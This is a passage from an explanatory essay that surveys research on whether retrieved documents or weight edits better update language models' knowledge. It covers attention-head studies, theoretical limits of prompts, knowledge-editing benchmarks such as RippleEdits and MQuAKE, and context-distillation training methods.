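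The two studies don't contradict each other, because one measured the response to a single item and the other the effect of several articles. Both used small models, so they are weak evidence about current systems. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* describes a 2026 forecasting agent that keeps a written summary of the evidence and revises its probability as new information arrives. In an alternative version, the model rates from 0 to 10 how typical the new information would be if the event were going to happen, and separately if it were not. A program, not the model, then uses these ratings to calculate the new odds by Bayes' rule.

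## What can a document change inside a fixed network?

The experiments so far compare a model's inputs with its outputs. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also record the numbers it computes in between, change some of them and see how the answer changes. This can reveal whether a document has erased a remembered answer or only outweighed it, which the output alone doesn't show.

Nearly all large language models are *transformers*. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, *attention heads* move information between tokens, and then a small network processes each token's vector separately. The heads and the network both add their results to the vectors. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to score every possible next token.

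For each token, an attention head scores that token and all earlier ones for relevance, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and averages information from the tokens in those proportions. Suppose the context says that the capital of Poland is London, and the question asks for Poland's capital. At the end of the question, one head might give "London" a share of 0.8, which copies information about London to the place where the model forms its answer. The frozen weights determine how the head calculates the shares, but the shares also depend on the text, so a document can change how information flows through the network.

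### Remembered answers and copied ones

Recalling a fact also depends on attention. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) found two attention heads that carry a country's name to the final token, where the model predicts the capital. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that a recalled answer is the sum of several contributions. When a model is asked which sport an athlete plays, some heads raise the scores of facts about the athlete, including irrelevant ones, while others raise the scores of sports in general. The right sport gets the highest score because both kinds of head contribute to it.

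A document adds a competing contribution to this sum. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) paired each of 248 countries with every wrong capital, producing 62,992 false statements, and placed each one before a question about the country's capital. They calculated how much each of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4b, a small open model, favored the memorized capital over the one in the context. They identified one "memory head", which consistently favored the memorized capital, and one "in-context head", which favored the capital in the context.

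They then multiplied the memory head's output by −0.7, which made the head lower the scores it used to raise. The share of answers taken from the context rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share of remembered answers fell from 43% to 4%. Pushing the model toward remembered answers was much harder. Amplifying the memory head raised their share only from 43% to 50%.

Yu and colleagues found that the memory head mainly promotes geographical words. When they applied the same multiplier to a dataset of more varied facts, such as which company developed a product, the model gave fewer answers from memory and from context, and more invalid ones. The head is probably part of how Pythia recalls places, rather than a general switch between memory and context.

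Even on questions about capitals, an attention head's role depends on how the document is written. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) compared a single false sentence with a fluent false passage. They removed heads one at a time from Gemma-2b, a small Google model, and ranked them by how much each removal raised the probability of the context's answer with the single sentence. For two of the top four, removal raised that probability by 0.13 and 0.11 with the single sentence but lowered it by 0.17 and 0.13 with the fluent passage.

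Heads in later layers use what earlier ones have added, so removing one head can change what the others do. Li and colleagues saw this when they combined changes that each made the model more likely to give its remembered answer despite a fluent passage. The probability of that answer rose from 0.03 to 0.12 with one change and to 0.24 with three, but fell back to 0.14 with ten.

To avoid this interference, they developed JuICE, which runs the model twice. It records the outputs of a few selected heads in the first run and adds scaled copies of those outputs in the second. The table compares JuICE with instructing the model which source to use. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of cases in which the model gave the correct remembered answer despite a fluent false passage, and the last three show the percentage in which it gave the context's answer on other datasets.

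| Model | Memory: no help | Memory: instruction | Memory: JuICE | Context: no help | Context: instruction | Context: JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 0.2 | 10.5 | 73.4 | 45.0 | 47.4 | 66.2 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.2 | 19.8 | 83.0 | 34.9 | 39.5 | 66.6 |

Without any passage, Gemma answered 78.1% of the first set of questions correctly. The false passage reduced this to almost zero, yet JuICE restored nearly all of the lost accuracy without supplying any new facts. So the passage had overridden the remembered answers without erasing them. If the same holds for rules, a model that reasons correctly from the new Section 574b still has the signature requirement in its weights, and something else in the context could lead it to apply that requirement again.

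Text that provides no evidence can still shift the balance between the answer given in the context and the one the model learned in training. Fouilhé and colleagues found that inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of context answers from 29% to 93% in one Pythia model, but lowered it in some other model families. They also compared the two answers after each layer, and in every family a clear gap appeared only in the second half of the network.

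### One direction that selects the source

Individual heads may be unreliable controls because they deliver answers rather than choose between them. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for the part of the model that makes the choice. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to obey instructions such as "Ignore the context", then copied internal values from a run with one instruction into a run with the opposite instruction. Copying the attention output of layers 12 to 16 was enough to reverse the model's choice. The context's answer became likely only after layer 24, so the earlier layers seem to select the source and later ones to fetch the answer.

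They then searched for a single direction in the vector after layer 16 that carries this choice. A vector's component along a direction is one number, in the way that a town's position has one number for how far north it lies. They replaced only that number:

new vector = old vector − its component along the direction + c × the direction

The model should answer from the context when c = 6 and from memory when c = −6. Minder and colleagues removed the written instruction and counted a question as correct only if the model gave the right answer under both settings. The trained model scored 83%, compared with 95% with the written instruction. The same direction also worked in the ordinary chat version of Llama, which scored 73% without any of this training. The team found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

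The method worked better when the model could copy the final answer from the context. For the sum (5 + 1)/2, the context might give 7 as the value of the whole expression, or only give 8 as the value of 5 + 1. In the second case the model has to halve the 8 itself, and models were generally worse at that. A model can therefore be set to rely on a document and still fail to use its information in later steps. Minder and colleagues leave open how far a model can use the context in the middle of a chain of reasoning.

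### New meanings for familiar words

A new rule sometimes changes how concepts relate, as when "email" and "valid objection" become compatible. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, tested whether context can change such relations inside a model. They placed unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a square grid. They then listed the words they passed while moving at random between neighbouring words, and gave the list to Llama-3.1-8B without showing or mentioning the grid.

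As the list grew, the vectors for the words rearranged themselves until they formed a grid too. In a similar test with a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but on almost opposite sides by layer 26, as the ring required. Park and colleagues measured this with an energy that is low when neighbours on the grid have similar vectors:

energy = sum, over all pairs of neighbours, of (distance between their vectors)²

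The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's next-word predictions began to improve rapidly. Repeating neighbours seen earlier in the list couldn't explain how the model's accuracy rose.

The old meanings persisted more when the words already had an order. Park and colleagues shuffled the days of the week into a new ring. The usual weekly cycle still accounted for the two largest patterns of variation in the vectors, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model still predicted the next day correctly under the new order, so it could act on the weaker of the two orders.

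But predicting the next word in a list is an easy use of a new structure. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested harder uses in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, with four open models (three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B). They used grids and straight lines of 16 or 25 words, and first confirmed that the models' vectors came to match these layouts.

In the first task, a model either continued the list directly or received it in a user's message and answered in its own turn, a few formatting tokens later. All the models reliably predicted valid next words in the first case but did poorly in the second. Their vectors matched the hidden structure about equally well in both cases, so the models had encoded the structure but couldn't use it reliably after a short delay.

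The second task required applying the structure to a new problem. The model was given the list, then examples of an unstated rule, such as pairing each word with the one two steps below it on the grid. If "wing" is two rows below "city", the two words form a pair. The model then had to complete a new pair. The list alone couldn't show which way was down, so the model also had to work that out from the examples.

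The open models mostly did badly. Their best scores on grids were around 40%, with 16 words and a rule of one or two steps. Picking any word that had appeared next to the given one would score about 30% on the one-step rule. When Lepori and colleagues stated each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75% on the smaller grid, so they could often find the rule when they had an explicit map. In the original task, the vectors of the words in the examples matched the grid less well than the vectors of the same words in the list, which suggests that the models didn't carry the grid's structure over from the list to the examples.

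Closed reasoning models did better, but only on simple structures. Lepori and colleagues gave GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two Gemini 2.5 models lists of 1,500 words, or 1,500 pairs of neighbours for the straight lines. Some had partial success on the lines, but accuracy collapsed on the grids. A lack of data can't explain the collapse, because a grid of 16 words has only 24 pairs of neighbours, and a random walk of 1,500 steps crosses each about 60 times on average. When given the coordinates, both Gemini models solved nearly every problem.

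Writing out steps may help a model recover a structure that it can't use from its vectors alone, but the evidence is mixed. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse throughout, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did substantially better. Newer models are much better at working out hidden rules in the ARC-AGI-3 games, so they may also do better on this test.

For retrieval, whether a document states a structure or leaves the model to infer it matters more than the models' exact scores. A statute states its rule, much as the coordinates give the layout of the grid. A collection of court decisions may only give examples of a rule, and a model could predict the wording of the next decision without being able to apply the rule to a different kind of case.

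### What one attention layer cannot do

These experiments tested particular models, but *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) gives a mathematical result that applies to any transformer, though only to one attention layer at a time. It concerns a *prefix*, which is anything placed before the text the model has to process, such as a retrieved document at the start of the context. Instead of words, researchers sometimes use a prefix of artificial vectors, which they optimise and insert at every layer. These vectors can do everything that ordinary text can, and more.

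At the end of a question about the tenant's objection, one attention head might have relevance scores of 6 for "email", 3 for "hardship" and 1 for "landlord", after the step that makes all scores positive. The scores total 10, so the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Adding a one-token prefix with a score of 10 raises the total to 20. The prefix receives a share of 0.5 and the other shares fall to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, so "email" still gets twice as much attention as "hardship".

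This holds for any scores. If S is the sum of the original scores and s₀ is the score of the prefix, then:

share of the prefix: a = s₀ / (s₀ + S)

new share of any other token = its score / (s₀ + S) = (1 − a) × its old share

The head's output is the average of the tokens' values in these proportions, so:

new output = a × (value of the prefix) + (1 − a) × (original output)

Suppose a single number from each value is 10 for "email", 2 for "hardship" and 0 for "landlord". The original output is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.6. If the prefix has the value −4, the new output is 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 6.6 = 1.3. The prefix changes the output substantially, but only by mixing in its own value, so it can't make the head attend more to "hardship" than to "email". Changing the model's weights could do that, because it would change the scores.

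Petrov and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a tiny transformer trained to sort numbers in ascending order. Its one attention head attended to the smallest numbers first. After they trained its weights further, the model could sort in descending order. When they optimised a prefix instead, the model still attended to the zeros first, and its output wasn't sorted at all. They conclude that prompts can bring out or combine skills from training, but can't teach a task that needs new attention patterns.

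*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) points out that the prefix's share, a, also depends on length. If the text after the prefix becomes ten times as long and its scores stay similar, S rises from 10 to 100 and a falls from 50% to about 9%. But if the prefix is long compared with the input, little of the original output remains.

### Why depth and written steps loosen the limit

The formula still allows a model to look things up in a document. When the prefix has many tokens, the "value of the prefix" is a weighted average over those tokens, and the weights can change with the question. The head can attend mainly to the clause about text form for one question and to the clause about deadlines for another. Petrov and colleagues found that the attention over their optimised prefixes hardly varied with the input, but those prefixes weren't documents with separate clauses.

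The formula also holds only if the vectors entering the layer are the same with and without the prefix. They are the same at the first layer, but by the second, the question's tokens have mixed in information from the document, so the head may score them differently. Suppose that with information from the new rule mixed in, "email" scores 2 instead of 6, while "hardship" stays at 3 and "landlord" at 1. Leaving out the prefix's share of attention, the proportions are now 33%, 50% and 17%, so "hardship" gets the most. In a deep network, then, a document can change the relative attention among the words of a question if the document comes first.

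Writing out intermediate steps loosens the limit further, because each new token passes through all the layers and then becomes part of the context. A model that can sort only in ascending order but can also copy a list backwards might write the ascending list first and then reverse it. Its heads would use two attention patterns they already had, in a new sequence. The tiny sorting model could not do this because it had learned only to sort.

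Even with many layers, training still determines how a model responds to what it reads. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) demonstrates this with coins. A predictor trained on coins of every possible bias, all equally likely, should expect heads with a probability of 2/3 after seeing one head. Suppose the new task uses only two kinds of coin, equally common, which land heads 10% or 90% of the time. A head then makes the second kind nine times as likely as the first, so the right prediction for the next flip is:

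0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

No sequence of earlier flips in the prompt can produce this behaviour. A balanced sequence moves the prediction after one head closer to 50%, and an unbalanced one moves the prediction for the first flip away from 50%, where it should be exactly. The study found that even optimised vectors couldn't adapt the predictor perfectly to two kinds of coin. Further training can, because it changes how the network updates its predictions.

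### Some network can run any program

Other proofs seem to show the opposite, that a prompt can make a fixed transformer do almost anything. *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (2024), also by Petrov, Torr and Bibi, proves that prompts can make a fixed transformer approximate any function in a broad class as closely as one likes. Other researchers have proved that prompting is Turing-complete, meaning that with a suitable prompt a fixed transformer can carry out any computation that a computer program can.

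A laptop's processor is fixed when it leaves the factory, but it can run programs written later because its designers built it to read and carry out instructions. The proofs similarly rely on networks designed for the purpose, according to the summary in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They show that frozen weights alone don't prevent a system from following a new procedure, but not whether a model trained to predict text can read and carry out instructions in this way.

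Ordinary text can also specify only a limited range of behaviour. Petrov and colleagues illustrate this with a model that reads one token and answers with one. With a vocabulary of 10 tokens, each of the 10 inputs has 10 possible answers, so there are 10¹⁰ (ten billion) ways to map inputs to answers. A one-token prompt can select at most 10 of these mappings, and at least 10 tokens are needed to cover them all. An artificial vector has no such limit. Petrov and colleagues constructed a transformer in which a single vector can select any of the ten billion mappings. The vector works as a lookup table from which the network reads the answer.

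Yu, Liu and colleagues prove that for some sets of questions, no transformer can produce every possible set of answers from text prompts of reasonable length. They also prove that short prompts rarely enable a model to do a task with long answers that it would otherwise fail, and that very long prompts tend to make it give the same answer to different questions. Prompts that grow in proportion to the length of the answers can avoid both problems in some networks. These theorems cover arbitrary sets of answers, including ones with no pattern. An amended statute is a much easier case, because one short rule determines the answers to many questions.

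### Does reading amount to changing the weights?

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, connect context and weights directly. They prove that adding a document to the context has the same effect on a transformer layer's output as leaving the document out and changing the layer's weights instead. The change affects the small network that follows attention. Let W be its first table of weights, x the token being processed, A(x) the attention output without the document and A(C, x) the output with it. The required change is:

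ΔW = W × [A(C, x) − A(x)] × A(x)ᵀ / |A(x)|²

Here A(x)ᵀ is the vector A(x) written as a row, and |A(x)| is its length. As an example with single numbers in place of vectors, suppose W is 3 and the document raises the attention output from 2 to 5. The next step receives 3 × 5 = 15. Without the document, the weight would have to be 7.5 to give the same result, since 7.5 × 2 = 15. The formula gives the difference between the weights 7.5 and 3 as 3 × 3 × 2 / 4 = 4.5.

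Each token needs its own weight change, so the formula doesn't describe a single, temporarily retrained network that has learned the document. If the document raises the attention output for another token in the same text from 4 to 5, the equivalent weight for that token is 15 / 4 = 3.75, not 7.5. Dherin and colleagues also stress that the model never computes these changes.

The equivalence also holds for any context, and even for a network with random weights. It would hold whether a model misread the new Section 574b or applied it correctly. So we can't use it to determine if a model has learned a rule, copied a phrase or done neither.

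Dherin and colleagues also show that the changes from successive tokens resemble gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights during training, though they acknowledge that any series of additions to the weights can be written in this form. The resemblance becomes exact in a simplified network with hand-chosen weights, where reading a set of examples is equivalent to one step of training on them. Their experiments used transformers that learn simple numerical functions from examples. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the formula to other token positions and later layers, but leaves models trained on language for future work.

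We can't predict from the limits or the proofs of universality what a trained language model will do with a retrieved procedure. The model might lack a skill that the procedure requires, as the sorting network did, or it might have every skill but fail to combine them when given the document. Current models can probably carry out each step of the procedure for tenancy files separately, so they are more likely to fail at combining the steps.

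## Does changing the weights work better than retrieval?

Anyone with access to a model's weights can put new information there instead of in the context. The model is then no longer frozen, but comparing the two methods helps show whether poor propagation is a weakness of retrieval or of language models in general.

*Knowledge editing* treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Lionel Messi, team and Inter Miami, and replaces the object. A well-known method, ROME, changes the weights in one of the small networks that follow attention. Suppose the vector k represents Messi there, W is a table of weights, and the model would answer "Inter Miami" if the table's output were v. Leaving out a term that protects other inputs, ROME adds this to the table:

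ΔW = (v − W × k) × kᵀ / |k|²

If W and k are single numbers, say 3 and 2, the output is 6. To make the output 10, the formula adds 4 × 2 / 4 = 2 to W, so W becomes 5 and the output is 5 × 2 = 10. The implicit weight change that Dherin and colleagues derived for a document has the same form, but an edit stays in the model and can affect every later input. MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once, and MEND trains a second network to turn an ordinary training step into a narrower change.

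*Further training*, or continued pretraining, resumes the model's original training on new documents. To save effort, developers may train only a *LoRA adapter*, a small set of added weights, and leave the original weights unchanged. Further training can use a whole news article without anyone breaking it into subjects and objects. But it trains the model to predict the article's words, not to draw conclusions from them.

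### One new fact and its consequences

Early tests of editing checked whether a model gave the new answer when the question was worded in several ways, and whether unrelated facts had stayed the same. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) objected that such tests leave out everything that follows from the new fact. They called these consequences *ripple effects* and built a benchmark, RippleEdits, with six kinds of test. In one example, an edit gives the musician Prince an extra sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

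| Test | What should be true after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's siblings include Prince |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson, Prince's full name, include Carminowe |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sister |
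| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is still the same person |

Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits and questions that the model could answer before the edit. Averaged over the six tests, the editing methods scored between 38% and 66%, depending on the model. The researchers then left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". This scored more than 10 points higher than ROME on GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) and 29 points higher on LLaMA (7 billion). But on the first kind of composition, for recent facts, GPT-NeoX scored 54.3% after a ROME edit and 29.0% with the fact in the prompt.

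In a sample of LLaMA's wrong answers after ROME edits, 20.5% were the old answer, 45% were refusals such as "unknown", and the rest were new errors or unrelated text. When the new fact was put in the context instead, 71% of the wrong answers were refusals, which are less likely to mislead a user than new errors.

### When the answer is several steps away

MQuAKE, another benchmark from 2023, asks questions that require combining two to four facts after an edit. If an edit makes the actress Ellie Kemper a citizen of Croatia, the model should name Croatia's head of state when asked who leads her country as head of state. *RIPPLECOT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares editing the weights with two ways of using the context. One states only the new fact. The other, the paper's own method, adds five worked examples that break similar questions into steps. The table shows the percentage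 of correct answers.

| Model and benchmark | ROME | MEMIT | Fact in context | Fact and worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MQuAKE | 18.1 | 12.3 | 67.2 | 81.7 |
| Vicuna-7B, MQuAKE | 12.2 | 9.0 | 20.6 | 87.3 |
| GPT-J, RippleEdits | 48.4 | 50.2 | 26.1 | 47.5 |
| Vicuna-7B, RippleEdits | 68.7 | 59.3 | 82.0 | 89.8 |

The third row is an exception, since both editing methods beat the bare fact in the context. Cohen and colleagues had left GPT-J out of their own test of putting facts in the context because too few of the edits and questions were usable. On MQuAKE, however, using the context scored higher than editing with both models, and the worked examples raised Vicuna's score from 20.6% to 87.3%. Vicuna evidently had the knowledge and skills to chain the facts, but the bare fact did not prompt it to.

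Editing also worked worse when many facts were changed at once. When Zhao and colleagues edited 3,000 cases together instead of one at a time, MEMIT's score on GPT-J fell from 12.3% to 1.8%. Their own method, which keeps the new facts outside the model and retrieves the relevant ones, barely changed, from 80.1% to 79.9%.

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies some reasons why ROME fails on multi-hop questions. If the edit is in a late layer, the new fact arrives after the layers that would have used it for the next hop. The edited model also tends to answer with the edited fact regardless of the question. Making the edit more than once almost doubled accuracy on two-hop questions, but made the model somewhat less accurate on unrelated facts and its text somewhat less fluent.

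Edits can be even more fragile in a reasoning model. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) reports that after ROME edits, Qwen3-32B gave the new answer to 90.3% of direct questions if it answered immediately, but to only 5.3% if it reasoned first. With AlphaEdit, a newer method, the figures were 96.5% and 17.5%. Rewording the questions alone cut ROME's score to 37.7%, so the edits seem to have tied the new answer to a particular way of asking, while a model that reasons at length will approach the fact in its own words.

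### News that changes more than a name

A typical edit replaces one name with another, but real news often changes what people should do. If H&M has left Russia, a model shouldn't recommend its Moscow stores. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Memorization vs. Reasoning*, built the Knowledge Update Playground to test this. They had GPT-4o invent plausible updates for 1,000 people, companies, landmarks and other subjects, and write five news articles about each. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on these articles, mixed with real news.

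In the direct questions, the models had to pick out the new fact. When the old fact was also among the choices, the best version of Llama picked the new one 45.1% of the time and the old one 45.4%. With retrieved passages in the context, the share of answers that picked the new fact rose to 82.2%. This was an easy test for retrieval, because the choices repeated wording from the articles.

Li and Goyal wrote 60 indirect questions about updates that both trained models had identified correctly when asked directly. Each question called for a list and didn't name the subject of the update. For example, one update said that the Edinburgh International Science Festival had given up all private sponsorship, and the question asked which events the investment firm Baillie Gifford still sponsored. The table shows what the responses implied, in percent, for each model's best training method.

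| Source of the new information | New fact | Old fact | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training, Llama | 0.8 | 83.2 | 16.0 |
| Further training, Mistral | 3.0 | 80.3 | 16.7 |
| Passages found by search | 16.8 | 66.2 | 17.0 |
| Correct passages supplied | 69.6 | 25.5 | 4.8 |

Li and Goyal summarise the trained models' results as below 2%, although their table lists 3.0% for Mistral. Both figures slightly understate the models' performance, because some good answers count as "neither", such as a list of sponsored events that leaves out the festival. Even if every "neither" response were right, the trained models would have avoided the old fact in only 15% to 22% of cases, compared with about 74% when the correct passages were in the context.

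The last two rows show that the results depend heavily on the search. A search program given a question about Baillie Gifford is unlikely to look for news about the festival. Even with the right article in the context, a quarter of the responses relied on the old fact.

### The same text in the context and in the weights

In those experiments the models already had beliefs about H&M or the festival. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, avoided this by using invented names and words. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the documents in its context, then asked it questions about what followed from them. For the largest sets they put only an eighth of the documents in the context, because longer contexts interfered with its answers.

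In one test, a model learned descriptions of fictional celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time", and then had to name the film's director. Fine-tuning scored near zero on such reversals, while putting the descriptions in the model's context gave an almost perfect score. The advantage of context was smaller for comparisons between nonsense words, such as inferring from "femp are more dangerous than glon" that glon are less dangerous than femp. Context was again much better for deductions like "All glon are yomp; all troff are glon; so all troff are yomp".

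Fine-tuning did beat chance on the deductions, perhaps because some valid conclusions also follow from simple word associations. It also beat chance on reversals within a larger body of connected facts about 110 categories of animals and objects. A model that has learned that birds include eagles may also have learned that eagles have wings, from which it could infer that eagles are birds. On the hardest questions, about categories for which the documents gave only the parent category, the context helped very little.

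Fine-tuning worked best when a model first drew inferences from the documents in its context. Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the documents and write out reversals and other inferences, which they added to the training text. Fine-tuning on this expanded text often beat putting the original documents in the context. The weights can therefore store such conclusions if they are written out before training.

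### Why retrieval may reach reasoning

One explanation for this pattern draws on old experiments with rats. Rats that were not hungry ignored the food in a maze, but ran straight to it when they were hungry later. They had learned something that was useless to them at the time, which psychologists call *latent learning*. The paper *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) claims that training a network's weights mostly fails to produce this kind of learning, and that retrieval can make up for that failure.

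Suppose that a model's only source about two philosophers is the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle".

| Question | Sentence in the context | Sentence seen only in training |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Right | Right |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Right | Usually wrong |

Training on a sentence adjusts the weights to make that sentence more probable as written. The sentence also supports answers to reversed questions, questions in other languages and questions that combine it with other facts. The model can work out those answers when the sentence is in its context. But training didn't reward it for storing them, and nobody could have listed all the questions that people would later ask.

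Retrieval keeps the original text and lets the model draw inferences from it after seeing the question. In the table, it moves the model from the lower right cell to the lower left one. On this account, retrieval can help even when the model already has the fact in its weights, because the fact may be stored in a form that answers only familiar questions. Retrieval puts the fact in the context, where the model can reason with it flexibly. A model trained on the new Section 574b might recite "text form" but miss its effect on M's deadline. With the section in its context, the model could work out that effect.

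Lampinen and colleagues trained small models on 4,096 secret codes, each of which translates 40 symbols. Some symbols appeared in a code's definition but never in the exercises that used the code. The models could recite the definitions, but they almost always failed to encode those symbols unless the definition was in the context. Models that received the relevant documents did very well. Retrieval also helped similar models find objects in a maze that they had often passed but never had as a goal, though they remained far from perfect.

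The researchers trained these models from scratch with retrieved documents in their context, rather than attaching a search engine to a frozen language model, and always included at least one relevant document. When the training text contained no examples in which one part of a document helped with another, the models with retrieval scored only about 12% on reversals and 6% on the untried symbols. Using context flexibly is therefore a skill that training has to put into the weights. Gemini had evidently learned it, since it could reverse and combine statements about invented things in its context.

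The need for a perfect search is harder to dismiss. According to the argument, retrieval helps most when the question is unlike anything the document says explicitly. Those are also the cases where a similarity search is most likely to miss the document, as it did with the festival.

### What retrieval costs, and what training can spoil

Retrieval also has to start again with each question. If 1,000 users ask about the same 10,000-token document, the model processes 10 million document tokens and retains nothing afterwards. *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason to train documents into the weights. It also cites the context space that documents take up and the care that retrieval requires. *Data Quality over Capacity* (2026) adds that context size limits how much of a collection can inform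 one answer.

Training a model to change one fact can affect others, a problem that retrieval avoids. An edit that overwrites the old Section 574b would make the model wrong about objections from December 2024, which the old wording still governs. Li and Goyal similarly say that a model should keep the old knowledge and use the new when a question calls for the latest information. With retrieval, an operator can store both versions with their dates, and removing a document removes its effect.

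It may also be unclear what should follow from an artificial edit. Cohen and colleagues say that moving Rome from Italy to France should change the language people speak there, but a city can change countries and keep its language. The edit itself doesn't determine which premise to drop, a choice that also arises in belief revision.

### Better ways to train a document into the weights

Several methods from 2026 train a model on the use of new information rather than its wording. Gao and colleagues begin with a short news story, for instance about a new chief executive of McDonald's called Robert Sterling. The model then writes questions that need the new fact as a middle step, such as what the slogan of Sterling's company is. One copy of the model, the teacher, answers with the story in its context. Another copy, the student, usually sees only the question, and training brings its answer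 probabilities close to the teacher's:

p(answer | question; new weights) ≈ p(answer | story, question; old weights)

The technique is called *context distillation*. When Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, this technique let it correctly answer 99.0% of questions that needed two or three new facts about officials, chief executives and headquarters. It scored 37.5% with ordinary fine-tuning and 20.8% with AlphaEdit. The scores are all multiples of about 1.04%, which suggests three runs on only 32 questions, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance.

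Implausible updates were harder to teach. On MQuAKE, the same training gave a score of only 43.6%, because the model often reverted to the old facts while reasoning. In one case, it produced the new fact that Harry Kendall Thaw had married Vishal Bhardwaj, labeled it fictional, and reverted to the old one. Training on the teacher's full reasoning as well as its answers raised the score to 83.0%. News stories also worked better than bare facts. When given a bare fact, the teacher sometimes wrote that it conflicted with reality but that the user wanted it, and the student learned to treat the update as temporary.

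Gao and colleagues conclude that updating knowledge is a problem of reasoning. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, disagrees. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that Lena Hart is now a citizen of Japan. The model can name her country, but when asked for her country's head of state, it tends to name the wrong person or answer "Japan". Shi argues that fine-tuning makes the model produce the word "Japan" near its output, but finding the head of state requires the idea of Japan in earlier layers, where the vector for "her country" still resembles her old country.

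As evidence, Shi replaced that vector with the one the model forms when it reads about Japan, and changed nothing else. On Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose from between 21% and 28%, depending on the training method, to about 55%. Shi then added the difference between the two vectors to what training has to reduce:

reading error = |vector for "her country" − vector for "Japan"|² / |vector for "Japan"|²

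In Qwen2.5-7B, this error was typically 0.70 before training, 0.79 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.16 with the new method, LEGIBLE. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered about 30% of such two-hop questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning and 62% to 71% with LEGIBLE. The LEGIBLE scores were higher than the 51% to 54% the same models scored on facts they already contained before the training.

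Shi also tried self-written multi-hop questions in the style of Gao and colleagues, which reached only 34% to 38%. But that version gave the teacher the bare fact, which Gao and colleagues had found to work badly, and the models had to answer without writing out steps. Each explanation may be right about a different failure. LEGIBLE also damaged nearby knowledge. Of the questions they had previously answered correctly about the same relation for other subjects, the models still got only 46% to 66% right. With retrieval, a document about Lena Hart can affect a question about someone else only if the search returns it.

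Researchers working with whole documents disagree about whether the student or the teacher model should write the practice answers in context distillation. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), the student writes them and the teacher corrects each token. This gave nearly perfect accuracy on questions unlike those in training, where ordinary fine-tuning did poorly. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested the same approach on two sets of questions about documents and found it consistently weaker than having the teacher write the answers. A student that has never seen the document can't guess its contents, so it may write a generic answer that gives the teacher little to correct.

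Talaei and colleagues combine the two approaches by having the teacher write only the tokens on which it and the student strongly disagree, while the student writes the rest. This reduced the harm to other abilities. After training on chemistry questions, the model's average on six general tests fell by 1.4 points, compared with 4.5 when the student wrote everything and 6.6 when the teacher did. Repairing such harm can raise scores more than learning the documents better does. *Inject, Align, Recover* (2026) reports average gains over plain fine-tuning of 3.6 points on questions about the documents and 12.1 points on general ability.

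*Data Quality over Capacity* reports that training an adapter on documents beat a basic keyword-search system, though with a caveat about how it scored the answers. Its largest collection had only 99 documents, so we can't infer how the two would compare on a national body of law.

Context distillation is meant to replace reasoning from a document in context, but it depends on the teacher's ability to do this. If the teacher reads the new Section 574b and wrongly accepts V's emailed notice, training will put that mistake into the student's weights, and replacing the document will no longer correct it.

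## Can retrieved methods, as opposed to facts, change how a model solves problems?

Most documents in the experiments so far supplied facts or rules, but a document can also supply a method, like the page with a procedure for tenancy files. Retrieving such a document is the most direct way to test whether a model can solve a problem by a method it would not otherwise use. The files and the law are the same with and without the page, so any change in how the model works must come from the page.

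Developers already store methods for *agents*, models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. A *skill* is a folder of written instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts and templates. The agent's software makes the folder available, and the model opens it when it seems relevant.

### Where a model's own methods come from

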